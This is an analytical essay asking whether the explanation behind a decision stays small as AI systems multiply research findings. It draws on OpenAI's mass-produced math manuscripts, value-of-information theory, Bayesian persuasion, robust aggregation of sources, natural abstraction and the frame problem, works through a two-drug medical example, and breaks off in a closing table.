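# Whether the explanation a decision needs stays small as machine results multiply

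## The question and how the size of an explanation is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce research results faster than people can study them. People could have only the results their decisions depend on explained to them, and leave the rest unread until somebody needs it. This helps only if the part they need stays small as the output grows. The question applies to decisions and explanations in general, and economists, complexity theorists, philosophers and doctors have each studied parts of it, usually for other reasons.

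### Output beyond what people can read

The largest recent case comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which can include a main result along with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the company already sells.

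Reading the results takes far more work. Many of the papers run to over 100 pages, and mathematicians are expected to need years to work out what the model has found, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Software can do some of the checking. OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can test each step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 percent, while Hindustan Times counts 127 problems, which would be about a third of the 372. Leech and colleagues add that nobody has yet confirmed that the computer-checked statements match the original problems. They report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the problems and special cases for another 27 percent. The collection began to change almost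 at once. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), though repairs on that scale are ordinary in research mathematics.

The count had climbed quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI announced one such result, the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points in the plane. It then announced a selection of ten in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. By September 21 the figure was more than 100, all from a model whose training had begun on August 28. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the pace surprised the company's mathematicians. These numbers don't give a reliable growth rate, because OpenAI chose what to count each time.

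Biologists faced the same situation earlier, and with less alarm. AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicts the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Looking at one structure a minute, day and night, would take a person about 380 years. Biologists instead look up the protein they are working on and ignore the others. The proposal to explain only what matters would have everyone do roughly the same with everything.

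Mathematicians have been less willing to treat an archive that way. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes their norm that a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it. AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, points out that an AI system can now output an argument that the person who prompted it can neither follow nor check. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that when the October manuscripts appeared, the group called their publication the start of a process, since people still needed time to understand the work and fit it into what they knew. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) was harsher, calling the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power"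 and denying that the release advances the subject at all.

### Verified and understood findings

These complaints rest on a distinction that Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make explicit in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. A *verified* finding is a claim that somebody has checked by a method the scientific community accepts: the authors' own validation, an independent replication, or a formal proof check. An *understood* finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. Heidari and Mohseni argue that if AI output grows faster than people can absorb it, the understood share of verified findings must fall.

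The argument is close to arithmetic. Suppose a field verifies 100 findings a year and people come to understand 80 of them. If machines raise the number of verified findings to 1,000 and people can still take in only 80, the understood share drops from 80 percent to 8 percent, even though people understand as much as before. These numbers are invented, and Heidari and Mohseni offer no measured ones. Their claim holds only if verified findings multiply faster than people's capacity to understand them. That looks plausible for mathematics in late 2026, given the contrast between three hours of computing and years of reading. But this capacity isn't fixed, so the gap could narrow. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding major AI results, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with the help of AI.

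Heidari and Mohseni accept that people will act on some findings before understanding them. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni want such findings to be labelled and explained in order of priority. Priority would go to findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that bear on what science should pursue and what its results mean for people. This is similar to the proposal to explain only what decisions depend on, but it sets no limit on how many findings are to be explained, and Heidari and Mohseni do not estimate the number.

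The aims differ too. Heidari and Mohseni hold that science exists partly so that people collectively understand the world. Explaining only what a decision depends on has the narrower aim of showing the person making it the reasons for the decision. It could fully succeed while the share of results that people understand kept falling.

Some results may be impossible to explain to people at any length. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) compares this to chess, where the strongest programs play moves that grandmasters cannot always explain and trust only because the program wins. A scientific theory might likewise predict well even though no human could follow it. Choosing fewer results to explain would not help in that case, so the question of size applies only to findings that a person could understand, given enough time.

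### One doctor, two drugs, twenty findings

Suppose a doctor must choose between drug A and drug B for a patient with a heart condition, and has twenty findings on file.

A *result*, or *finding*, is one claim produced by research, whether by people or machines, such as a theorem, a measured effect or a flagged scan. A *decision* is a choice that a person or group makes among stated options whose payoffs depend on facts not fully known. A finding is *decision-relevant* if it could change which option is best for a given decision.

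Three of the doctor's twenty findings meet that test. One study looked at whether drug A builds up to harmful levels in people with weak kidneys, which this patient has. Another measured how badly drug B reacts with a blood thinner the patient already takes. A trial compared how well the two drugs protect the heart. If any of these had come out differently, the other drug might have been better. None of the remaining seventeen findings could have changed which drug was better.

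Some of the seventeen may still be important. Suppose drugs A and B raise the risk of a liver complaint by the same amount. The patient will care about that a great deal, but it gives no reason to choose one drug over the other. If the options were drug A or no drug, the same finding might well change the choice. A finding's relevance depends on the decision, and can change when the options change.

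The *recommendation* states which option to take, such as "Prescribe drug B." The *explanation* consists of the findings, and the links between them, that let a person see why that option is best. In this case, the explanation might be that drug A protects the heart somewhat better but builds up in patients with weak kidneys, and the harm outweighs the extra protection, while drug B reacts only mildly with the blood thinner. A doctor who has only the recommendation can only obey or refuse it, but one who also has the explanation can notice that the patient's kidneys have recovered since the last test and change the prescription.

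Relevance comes in degrees, and decision theorists measure them with the *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before. For one finding it is

value of information = E[best expected payoff once the finding is known] − best expected payoff without it

where E stands for the average over the ways the finding could turn out, each weighted by its probability.

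Suppose the doctor has considered everything except the kidney study and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that drug A builds up in such patients. Drug A would give the patient 10 extra months of good health if it does not build up and 2 if it does. Drug B would give 7 either way. Without the study, the doctor prescribes A, which gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 months on average. With the study, the doctor prescribes A if it does not build up and B if it does, which gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 7 = 9.25 months on average. The study is therefore worth 1.25 months to this decision. The liver finding is worth nothing to it, because the doctor would choose the same drug whatever the finding had been.

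If the chance of a build-up were 1 percent instead of 25, the kidney study could still reverse the choice, but it would be worth only 0.05 months, or about a day and a half. Whether it belongs in the explanation would then depend on how much a finding must be worth to be included. Someone who counts every finding that could reverse the choice will get a longer explanation than someone who leaves out findings worth less than a day or two, so they could disagree about whether explanations are growing even when they look at the same file.

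Somebody also has to pick out the three findings. King recalls an old difficulty for AI systems, determining which knowledge is relevant to a problem, and thinks it matters less in science because scientific problems are narrow. A doctor's decision is often broader. If a machine picks the findings, the doctor who reads only those three has to trust that the other seventeen do not matter.

### Three measures of size

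"How much does the doctor need to be told?" can refer to the length of the recommendation, to the length of the explanation for this one patient, or to the total that the doctor must grasp across all the decisions he or she faces. The answers can differ enormously. Suppose that AI systems work through trial records and genetic data until the file on the two drugs holds 200 findings, and that the doctor, who now sees more kinds of patient, has more decisions to make about them. With invented numbers, the change might look like this:

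| | 20 findings on file | 200 findings on file |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation for this patient | "Prescribe drug B" | "Prescribe drug B" |
| Explanation for this patient | 3 findings | 12 findings |
| Total over the doctor's decisions about the two drugs | 9 different findings, 5 decisions | 150 different findings, 40 decisions |

The recommendation is the same length as before because it still picks one of two options, and its length depends only on the number of options. The argument that explanations stay small starts from this limit. The explanation, however, has quadrupled from three findings to twelve, because nine of the new findings (on the patient's genes, say, or on other medicines) could also change the choice. If all 180 new findings had concerned side effects that the drugs share, the explanation would still consist of three findings.

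The total can grow even if every single explanation stays at three. Seven decisions with three findings each have room for 21, enough to take in the whole of the original file of twenty. Or all seven could turn on the same three. In general, if E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ are the sets of findings that explain n decisions, the total T is the number of different findings in all the sets together, and

size of the largest set ≤ T ≤ size of E₁ + size of E₂ + … + size of Eₙ

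while T can never exceed the number of findings on file. Where T falls between these limits depends on how far the explanations overlap.

For a society, the total covers everyone's decisions, and no single person has to understand all of it. Heidari and Mohseni allow understanding to be collective, spread across many people who depend on one another, provided that human beings hold each part of it. A hospital can manage a total too large for any one of its doctors, as long as it isn't too large for the whole staff.

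Counting findings is a crude measure because it ignores the length of their proofs. A finding that takes one line to state and 100 pages to prove still counts as one item. This is reasonable as long as the person deciding can accept the finding as verified and needs to know only what it claims. When the verification can't be trusted, as happened with the three manuscripts that had the sign error, the explanation must also include the proof, so it gets longer even though the number of findings stays the same.

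### Where the two positions part

One view is that the explanation a decision needs stays small however many results machines add. The opposing view is that it grows with the number of results, if not for each decision then in total. Both views combine narrower claims from economics, complexity theory, philosophy and medicine. Neither is a named position that anyone has defended as a whole, so each author should be credited only with the claim they made.

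They disagree on four points. The most basic is how many findings a decision depends on and how strongly those findings interact, since a finding that seems irrelevant by itself may matter in combination with another. The second is whether many small explanations draw on the same few findings or add up to a large total. The third is how finely the options are divided. A doctor who can vary the dose, timing and combination of drugs has far more than two options, and findings that didn't affect the choice between A and B may affect these finer choices, perhaps until every finding matters to some decision. The fourth is whether new results keep changing decisions or mostly leave them as they were.

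## The case that it stays small

One reason to think explanations stay small is that most decisions offer only a few options. Economists have also argued that additional evidence on a single question becomes less valuable as it accumulates, and that people can often act on a short summary of a system too large for anyone to know in full. They were studying other problems, so much of the case depends on how far their results apply here.

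### Naming an option

Naming one of k options takes at most log₂(k) bits, rounded up to a whole number, however many findings inform the choice. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Naming one of two drugs takes one bit, one of a thousand treatment plans takes ten, and one of a million takes twenty.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that an adviser never needs more distinct messages than the person being advised has options. In its model, the adviser (the sender) chooses an investigation and must report its result truthfully, and the other person (the receiver) hears the result and then acts. The investigation might have hundreds of possible results, but the sender can achieve the same thing with an investigation whose only possible results are recommended actions, which the receiver always follows.

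The explanation can stay small because messages that lead to the same action can be merged. Suppose a hospital pharmacist could send the doctor fifty different reports, thirty of which would lead the doctor to prescribe drug B and twenty drug A. If the pharmacist replaces the thirty with one message, "Prescribe drug B," the doctor no longer knows which report lies behind it. But B was the better choice under every one of them, so it is also the better choice on average. The doctor therefore prescribes the same drug as before in every case, and the patients do just as well.

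In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor and a judge both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants convictions. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. Each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still can't do better by ignoring it.

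This is a good reason not to confuse a recommendation with an explanation. A judge who saw the forensic tests and witness statements might have distinguished some innocent defendants from guilty ones, or at least asked for another test. The one-bit message gives the judge nothing to examine. An honest adviser would not design the message this way, but somebody who hears only "convict" or "prescribe drug B" cannot tell an honest adviser from the prosecutor. The limit of log₂(k) bits applies to the recommendation, which nobody expected to grow.

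The number of options limits how many comparisons an explanation needs. To explain why one of k options is best, somebody has to show that it beats each of the other k − 1, which takes one comparison for two drugs and nine for ten. New findings add comparisons only if they add options. But they can make each comparison longer, so the case that the explanation stays small also needs some limit on the evidence that goes into a comparison.

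### How many sources a cautious person needs

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) gives a limit on evidence for a decision-maker who knows how reliable each source of information is by itself but not how the sources correlate. The decision-maker picks the strategy that does best under the least favourable correlation.

In their example, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) writes a guideline for a new Covid treatment. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. The treatment has a value of 30 for a patient with Covid and -20 for a patient with flu. One study has found that 90 percent of Covid patients and 50 percent of flu patients cough. Another has found that 50 percent of Covid patients and 90 percent of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

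If the CDC treats everyone who coughs, the average payoff is

½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5

and if it treats everyone without a fever, the average is 6.5. It could also try to use both symptoms. If they occurred independently within each disease, the best rule would be to treat everyone except patients who have a fever and no cough, for an average of 8.75. But the symptoms might go together in some other way, and under the worst correlation the same rule yields only 7.5. The cautious choice is to go by the cough alone. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that this holds in general: with two options and two possible states of the world (here, Covid or flu), a cautious decision-maker can't improve on using the single best source, however many sources there are.

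With more options, the decision-maker may need more sources, but still not many. Suppose the CDC must choose between a conservative treatment, an intermediate one and an aggressive one, with these payoffs:

| | Conservative | Intermediate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has Covid | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Patient has flu | 0 | −20 | −50 |

Moving from conservative to intermediate treatment gains 30 if correct and loses 20 if mistaken, and a cough is the better guide to that step. Moving from intermediate to aggressive treatment gains 20 or loses 30, so a mistake loses more than a correct choice gains. The absence of fever is the better guide here because few flu patients have no fever. The CDC can therefore choose among three treatments with two sources by starting every patient on the conservative one, then moving up one step for a cough and one step for the absence of fever.

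Any decision with two states can be split into steps in this way. When the k worthwhile options are in order, there are k − 1 steps between neighbours. Each step has a best source, so k − 1 sources are always enough. Ten options need at most nine sources, whether the decision-maker has a hundred sources to choose from or a hundred thousand. A new source makes a difference only if it beats all the others at one of the steps, where it replaces an older one. The decision-maker can ignore a source that is fairly good at every step but best at none.

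I find this a much better argument for small explanations than the limit on messages, because it limits the evidence itself.

The guarantee's weak point is that it assumes two states, and it loosens quickly with more. For a choice between two options, the general formula of de Oliveira and colleagues allows up to 6 sources with four states, 71 with ten and 466 with twenty. These are upper limits, and a real decision may need far fewer sources, but limits this high give little assurance that the number will be small. The doctor's choice depended on three findings. If the fact behind each has two possibilities, there are eight states and the formula allows up to 39 sources.

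New research can also add states. Twenty yes-or-no facts that bear on a choice combine to make more than a million states. So the limit holds well when machines produce more evidence about the same few possibilities, but poorly when they discover new things that could matter.

By being cautious, the CDC also gives up the difference between 8.75 and 8.5 if the symptoms really are independent. A study of the two together would let it recover that difference. De Oliveira and colleagues would count that study as a single source, so the number of sources would stay at one, but the doctor would have to follow a rule about two symptoms instead of one.

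They also examine the case where several advisers pass on only their recommendations. The decision-maker loses nothing with one adviser, and a cautious decision-maker loses nothing with several advisers if there are only two states. With several advisers and three or more states, the loss can be large. In one of their examples, each of two sources leads to the same recommendation whatever its finding, so hearing both recommendations is no better than hearing neither, and the decision-maker can secure a payoff of 1.1. The underlying findings together reveal the state completely, which lets the decision-maker secure a payoff of 2. Findings like these are complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and a person who hears only recommendations can't combine them.

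### More evidence on the same question

The liver finding was worth nothing to the doctor because it could not change the choice. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows that information has positive value if and only if there is some chance that it will make a currently best option no longer best. In the kidney example, drug A gives 10 − 8p months of good health on average, where p is the probability that the drug builds up, and drug B gives 7, so A is better as long as p is below 37.5 percent. The doctor's initial estimate of p is 25 percent, so a study that could only move it to somewhere between 10 and 35 percent would be worthless for this choice.

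As evidence accumulates, reversals become rare. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, work out how rare. Their decision-maker has finitely many options, faces finitely many possible states, and buys n signals of the same kind before choosing. The signals are independent once the true state is fixed, so one signal's error makes another's no more likely. Moscarini and Smith compare the expected payoff after n signals with the payoff of somebody who knows the state for certain. For large n,

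remaining gap ≈ c × ρⁿ / √n

Here c depends on the decision-maker's payoffs and starting beliefs. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the signal. It measures how much the signal's possible results overlap between the two states, so a better signal has a lower ρ. Since ρ is below 1, the gap shrinks exponentially, and beyond some point each additional signal is worth less than the one before. With more than two states, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines ρ.

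Suppose drug A either builds up in patients with weak kidneys or does not, and both are equally likely at first. Each study gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and the doctor accepts the answer that most of the studies give.

| Studies | Majority is right | Gain from the last two studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | |
| 3 | 78.4% | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.3 points |
| 7 | 87.4% | 3.7 points |
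| 11 | 92.2% | 2.1 points |
| 21 | 97.4% | 0.6 points |

With three studies, the majority is right with probability 0.784, which is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). After 21 studies, the doctor is wrong 2.6 percent of the time. Two more studies would remove about 19 percent of that error, and the share removed by each further pair falls towards 16 percent. At that limit, each added study multiplies the error by an average of about 0.917, which is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3). After 101 studies, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 times.

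The table goes up in twos because the second study does not improve the doctor's decision. If it agrees with the first, the doctor does what the first study already suggested, and if it disagrees, the doctor has no reason to prefer either option. The same is true of every even-numbered study. Moscarini and Smith's exact formula does not cover signals like this one, whose evidence always comes in equal steps, so their constant c does not apply here. The error still falls exponentially.

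The number of worthwhile studies therefore rises slowly, which helps keep explanations small. Suppose the doctor ignores any study worth less than some small amount. Making that amount ten times smaller adds only about 26 studies to the list, as does making the decision ten times more important. Better studies shorten the list. If each were right 90 percent of the time, the same tenfold change would add about five. Moscarini and Smith show that as signals get cheaper, the number a buyer wants rises only logarithmically. If AI made studies a thousand times cheaper, the doctor would have a use for perhaps 80 more. Researchers might not stop there, since doctors have gone on running trials after a question was settled.

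For signals of this kind, the doctor needs only the total weight of evidence, not a description of each study. When all the studies are equally reliable, a count gives that total. "Fourteen of 21 studies found that drug A builds up" is a complete account of what the studies contribute to the decision, and the same sentence about 2,100 studies would be just as short.

The theorem applies only to repeated evidence on one question, such as a 22nd study of drug A and the kidneys. It doesn't cover the first study of drug A and a gene, and when the doctor's file grew from 20 findings to 200, the new findings that mattered were about the patient's genes and other medicines. The theorem also assumes that the studies are independent. If all 21 research teams had used the same faulty blood test, the later studies would add even less than the table suggests, but the error would level off well above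 zero.

The decline also depends on holding the decision fixed. Moscarini and Smith contrast their theorem with a result by the statistician Enno Mammen, who looked at whichever decision gains most from one more signal and found that this gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. After 100 signals, 1/n is one in a hundred, while 0.917ⁿ is about one in 6,000. A doctor with one choice to make can therefore soon stop reading, while a library that must serve every possible decision has reason to keep collecting for much longer.

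### When the first scrap is worth nothing

Further evidence on a question eventually becomes less valuable, but not necessarily from the start. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are finitely many options, each is best over a range of beliefs, so a small shift in belief will not lead someone who starts well inside that range to change their choice.

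The value of an additional study can rise before it falls. For example, a doctor might already be 90 percent sure that drug A is safe for the kidneys, and be willing to switch drugs only if it seemed more likely than not to build up. Each study is right 70 percent of the time, as before. One or two contrary studies would not change the doctor's mind, so the first two studies do not improve the decision. Three contrary studies out of three would, so adding the third study raises the doctor's chance of being right from 90 percent to 91.

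This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep explanations short by testing findings one at a time. Each of the three studies would fail the relevance test on its own, and an assistant that discarded them for that reason would lose the whole percentage point.

Whitmeyer replies that the problem comes from how people measure the quantity of information. He measures it by how far the information is expected to move beliefs, and values each quantity by what the best possible information of that quantity would be worth. Measured this way, the value is concave, so each equal addition is worth no more than the one before it. The first small amount always has positive value.

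In the kidney example, a weak study might leave the doctor's probability of a build-up at either 20 or 30 percent, with equal chances. Both are below 37.5 percent, so the study is worthless. A different study might have a 1.2 percent chance of settling the question and otherwise reveal nothing. Measured by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, the two studies provide the same amount of information. But a full answer is worth 1.25 months of good health, so the second study's 1.2 percent chance of providing one is worth about 0.015 months, or eleven hours.

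Whitmeyer's proof uses the same randomization trick. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to run the best study that provides a small quantity of information or the best one that provides a large quantity. The coin toss provides the average of the two quantities and the average of the two values. The best study that provides that average quantity must be worth at least as much, which is what concavity requires. He shows that the result also holds for a cautious decision-maker who prepares for the worst among several possible starting beliefs.

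He then assumes the opposite, that for any given amount of information, somebody picks the least useful. The first small amount is then worth nothing from almost any starting belief. So whether value diminishes from the start depends on who picks the information and how well. This supports explanation on request, where a system produces an explanation when a particular decision comes up and can choose findings to suit it, unlike an explanation prepared in advance for everybody.

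The support is limited, because Whitmeyer lets the person choosing design any study, while the doctor's assistant has to work with the studies in the file. If none of those has even a small chance of settling the question, no single finding will give the doctor a reason to listen, and the assistant must put several together.

### Short summaries of large systems

Sometimes the relevant information has already been combined before it reaches the person making the decision. Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known example in 1945, in an essay on how a society uses knowledge that no single person has. Suppose someone in the world finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin is lost. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer who uses tin needs to know only that it costs more and that it would be wise to use less. Hayek thought it significant that the manufacturer need not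 know which event occurred. Some users switch to substitutes, the substitutes become more expensive too, and the people who use those cut back, most of them without having heard anything about tin.

One number thus summarizes many facts about mines, ships and factories. Every buyer uses the same number, so the total that all buyers must know also stays small. Neither the limit on options nor the declining value of evidence guarantees that this total stays small.

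Hayek was arguing against central planning and made no claim about research results. Prices summarise facts about tin because people who know those facts buy and sell it. Nobody trades theorems or side effects in a way that would reduce them to one number. A price is also closer to a recommendation than to an explanation, since a buyer who sees the price of tin rise can decide to use less without knowing why it rose. That is enough for this week's order, but a cannery deciding whether to rebuild its production line for aluminium would want to know whether the price rose because of a strike, which might end next month, or an exhausted mine.

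John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), has proposed that short summaries are common throughout nature, not only in markets. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, complicated systems have small, high-level summaries, and many different minds, human or artificial, come to use the same ones. A spinning gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting what it will do to the next gear takes little more than its speed of rotation. A mouse running from a cat should track where the cat is heading and can ignore how each hair on it moves. Noise wipes out the small details before they can affect anything far away, but a quantity like the gear's speed survives because one can estimate it from any patch of the metal.

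Doctors use this kind of summary when they adjust many drug doses by a single estimate of how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, without following what happens in each part of the kidney. If the hypothesis holds widely, thousands of new findings about the details of a system would affect most decisions through a few quantities that people already understand, so the explanation could focus on those quantities.

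Wentworth's main mathematical support is a result he calls the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which children whisper a message along a line. It concerns a chain of variables M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Information about M₁ can't increase along such a chain, and it can't fall below zero, so it must settle at some level. Far along the chain, then, one step preserves almost everything that the step before it still contained about M₁:

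P(M₁ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁) for large n

Wentworth sometimes cited this as a reason to expect that distant parts of a system affect one another only through a few summary numbers.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who wrote out a full proof of the theorem, objected that it puts no limit on the size of the summary, because it also applies to chains in which nothing gets lost. If each person in a line hands on a perfect photocopy of a 1,000-page book, the summary is the whole book. Wentworth largely accepted the point. He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that few quantities would be preserved, and he conceded that this may not be true in general.

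Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that the theorem measures only how much information a summary contains, not how hard it is to use. A scrambled copy of a message contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who can't unscramble it. So a summary might be short but mean nothing to a person. Wentworth agreed with this too, and said he was working on it.

Experiments would have to settle the hypothesis, and the evidence so far is mixed. Researchers who compare separately trained neural networks often find similar features in them, but also find features that appear in one network and not in another. The argument from noise is convincing for gears, where the path of a single atom never matters, but less so for patients. One changed letter in a gene can determine whether the body clears a drug quickly or lets it build up, and noise between the gene and the prescription does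 not erase that effect.

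## The case that it grows

One letter in a gene can affect what a doctor prescribes, and explaining how takes chemistry, physiology and medicine. Nobody could have guessed this connection from the prescription alone. People who expect explanations to grow think such connections are common. If a finding from any field might matter to a decision in any other, every new finding might belong in the explanation, and machines can produce a great many findings.

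### Any fact, any belief

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, made the broadest claim of this kind in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, which was about how people think and used scientific research as a comparison. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), Fodor explained that perception uses only part of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to a viewer who has learned that they are the same length. But a person working out what to believe can draw on anything they know, and Fodor held that scientists testing a hypothesis can do the same.

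He argued that scientific confirmation has two properties. It is *isotropic*: the facts relevant to a hypothesis may come from anywhere in established knowledge. In principle, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only people could think of the connection. It is also *Quineian*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well a hypothesis is supported depends on the whole body of belief. Even if two theories of the stars made all the same predictions, one might be better supported because it fits more simply with everything else people believe.

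If findings are isotropic, any field could be a source for the doctor's explanation. If they are also Quineian, even a list of three findings is incomplete, because the reasons for trusting each one are spread across the rest of science.

Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, objected in a commentary printed with Fodor's summary that scientists appeal to only a very restricted range of facts. He wrote that astrophysicists never cite botany except on a whim, and he defied Fodor to find a sane twentieth-century paper that considered whether the two subjects were consistent. He overstated this a little, since the astronomer A. E. Douglass had spent much of his career examining tree rings for traces of the sunspot cycle. But one such case does not make botany a regular part of astronomy, and Glymour's general point holds. Researchers learn which fields they can ignore, and they reconsider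 only when they find a contradiction. Distant fields also tend to influence each other through a few intermediate theories, so a chemist whose work agrees with quantum theory does not have to check it against each new result about fundamental particles.

In another commentary, the psychologist John Morton accused Fodor of moving from what is conceivable to what is inevitable. Having read Fodor's book could conceivably affect what somebody eats for lunch, but people do not consult all their beliefs before ordering. Defenders of small explanations need this reply, which distinguishes possible relevance from probable relevance. A doctor can reasonably leave out a finding that has one chance in a million of mattering.

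Even when every fact counts, the explanation may be short. Georges Rey, a philosopher who also commented on Fodor, pointed out that an election result depends on the whole electorate, yet people understand well how it comes about. Rey was defending the prospects of psychology, but his example also bears on explanation. "She won by 52 percent to 48" explains the outcome however many million people voted, because votes add up. If the effect of each vote depended on who else had voted, a tally would not be enough to explain the result. The case that the explanation grows depends heavily on findings adding up less simply than one would hope.

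### The work of ignoring things

Someone or something must still separate the findings that are probably relevant from those that only might be. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this difficulty famous with a story about three robots in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984).

The first robot learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The robot knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn when the bomb explodes. The designers then teach a third robot to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. Before the bomb goes off again, the designers shout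 at the robot, and it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, each of which it has to put on a list.

Researchers call this the *frame problem*, although the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes originally coined the term for a narrower difficulty in logic. Better evidence would not solve it. Dennett imagines giving the second robot perfect knowledge of the probabilities, so it knows that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there are no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. Only the last of these matters, and the robot still has to find it. Even if most findings are probably irrelevant, sorting them still takes work, and if the sorter examines them one at a time, that work grows with every new finding.

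According to a blog post, *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars answered that searching a very large store of propositions is manageable, and that there are better ways to do it than going through every item in order. The post objects that the robot's store is infinite, since it can go on deducing pointless truths about wheels forever. A file of research findings is finite, so Shanahan and Baars have the stronger argument on this point. Dennett was also writing about machines that reasoned from explicit lists of axioms, which is not how current AI systems work.

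The machine can do the sorting. If it reads 200 findings and hands over 12, the doctor reads 12, however much processing the sorting took. The explanation grows only when the doctor wants to check the selection. A report on why each of the other 188 findings does not matter would be like the third robot's list, and it would get longer with the file. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on the same problem in logical systems, where adding rules about relevance still produces all the unwanted conclusions, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". The doctor could instead check a random sample of the omissions, which need not grow with the file. That would catch a machine that is careless in general but would probably miss a single important omission.

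### Free information

Fodor and Dennett were concerned with relevance to beliefs and plans, while the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem about decisions. In 1967 he showed that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). The philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931.

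The proof is short. Let e stand for the possible outcomes of a finding, a for the available options and u for the payoff. Then

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × E[u(a) | e]

The left side is the average payoff of somebody who learns the outcome and then chooses the best option for it. The right side is the average payoff of somebody who must pick one option in advance. The person who learns the outcome can still choose the option they would have picked in advance, so they can't do worse on average. They do strictly better if, for some outcome with a positive probability, another option is better than that one. In the kidney example, the left side is 9.25 months of good health and the right side is 8.

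In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended the theorem to people who revise their beliefs on evidence they don't fully trust. Much of what machines now produce is evidence of this kind.

For a single decision, none of this conflicts with the case for small explanations. The liver finding is still worth nothing to the choice between drugs A and B. But a free finding can't have a negative expected value in any decision, so when we add up its value over all the decisions people face, no losses offset the gains, and a finding that is useless in 999 decisions and useful in one is worth having.

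Suppose the doctor has 200 findings on file, and each has a 1 percent chance of being relevant to any given decision, independently of the others. An average explanation then contains two findings. The chance that a particular finding is relevant to at least one of n decisions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which gives these totals:

| Decisions | Average explanation | Different findings needed in total |
|---|---|---|
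| 1 | 2 findings | 2 |
| 40 | 2 findings | 66 |
| 100 | 2 findings | 127 |
| 500 | 2 findings | 199 |

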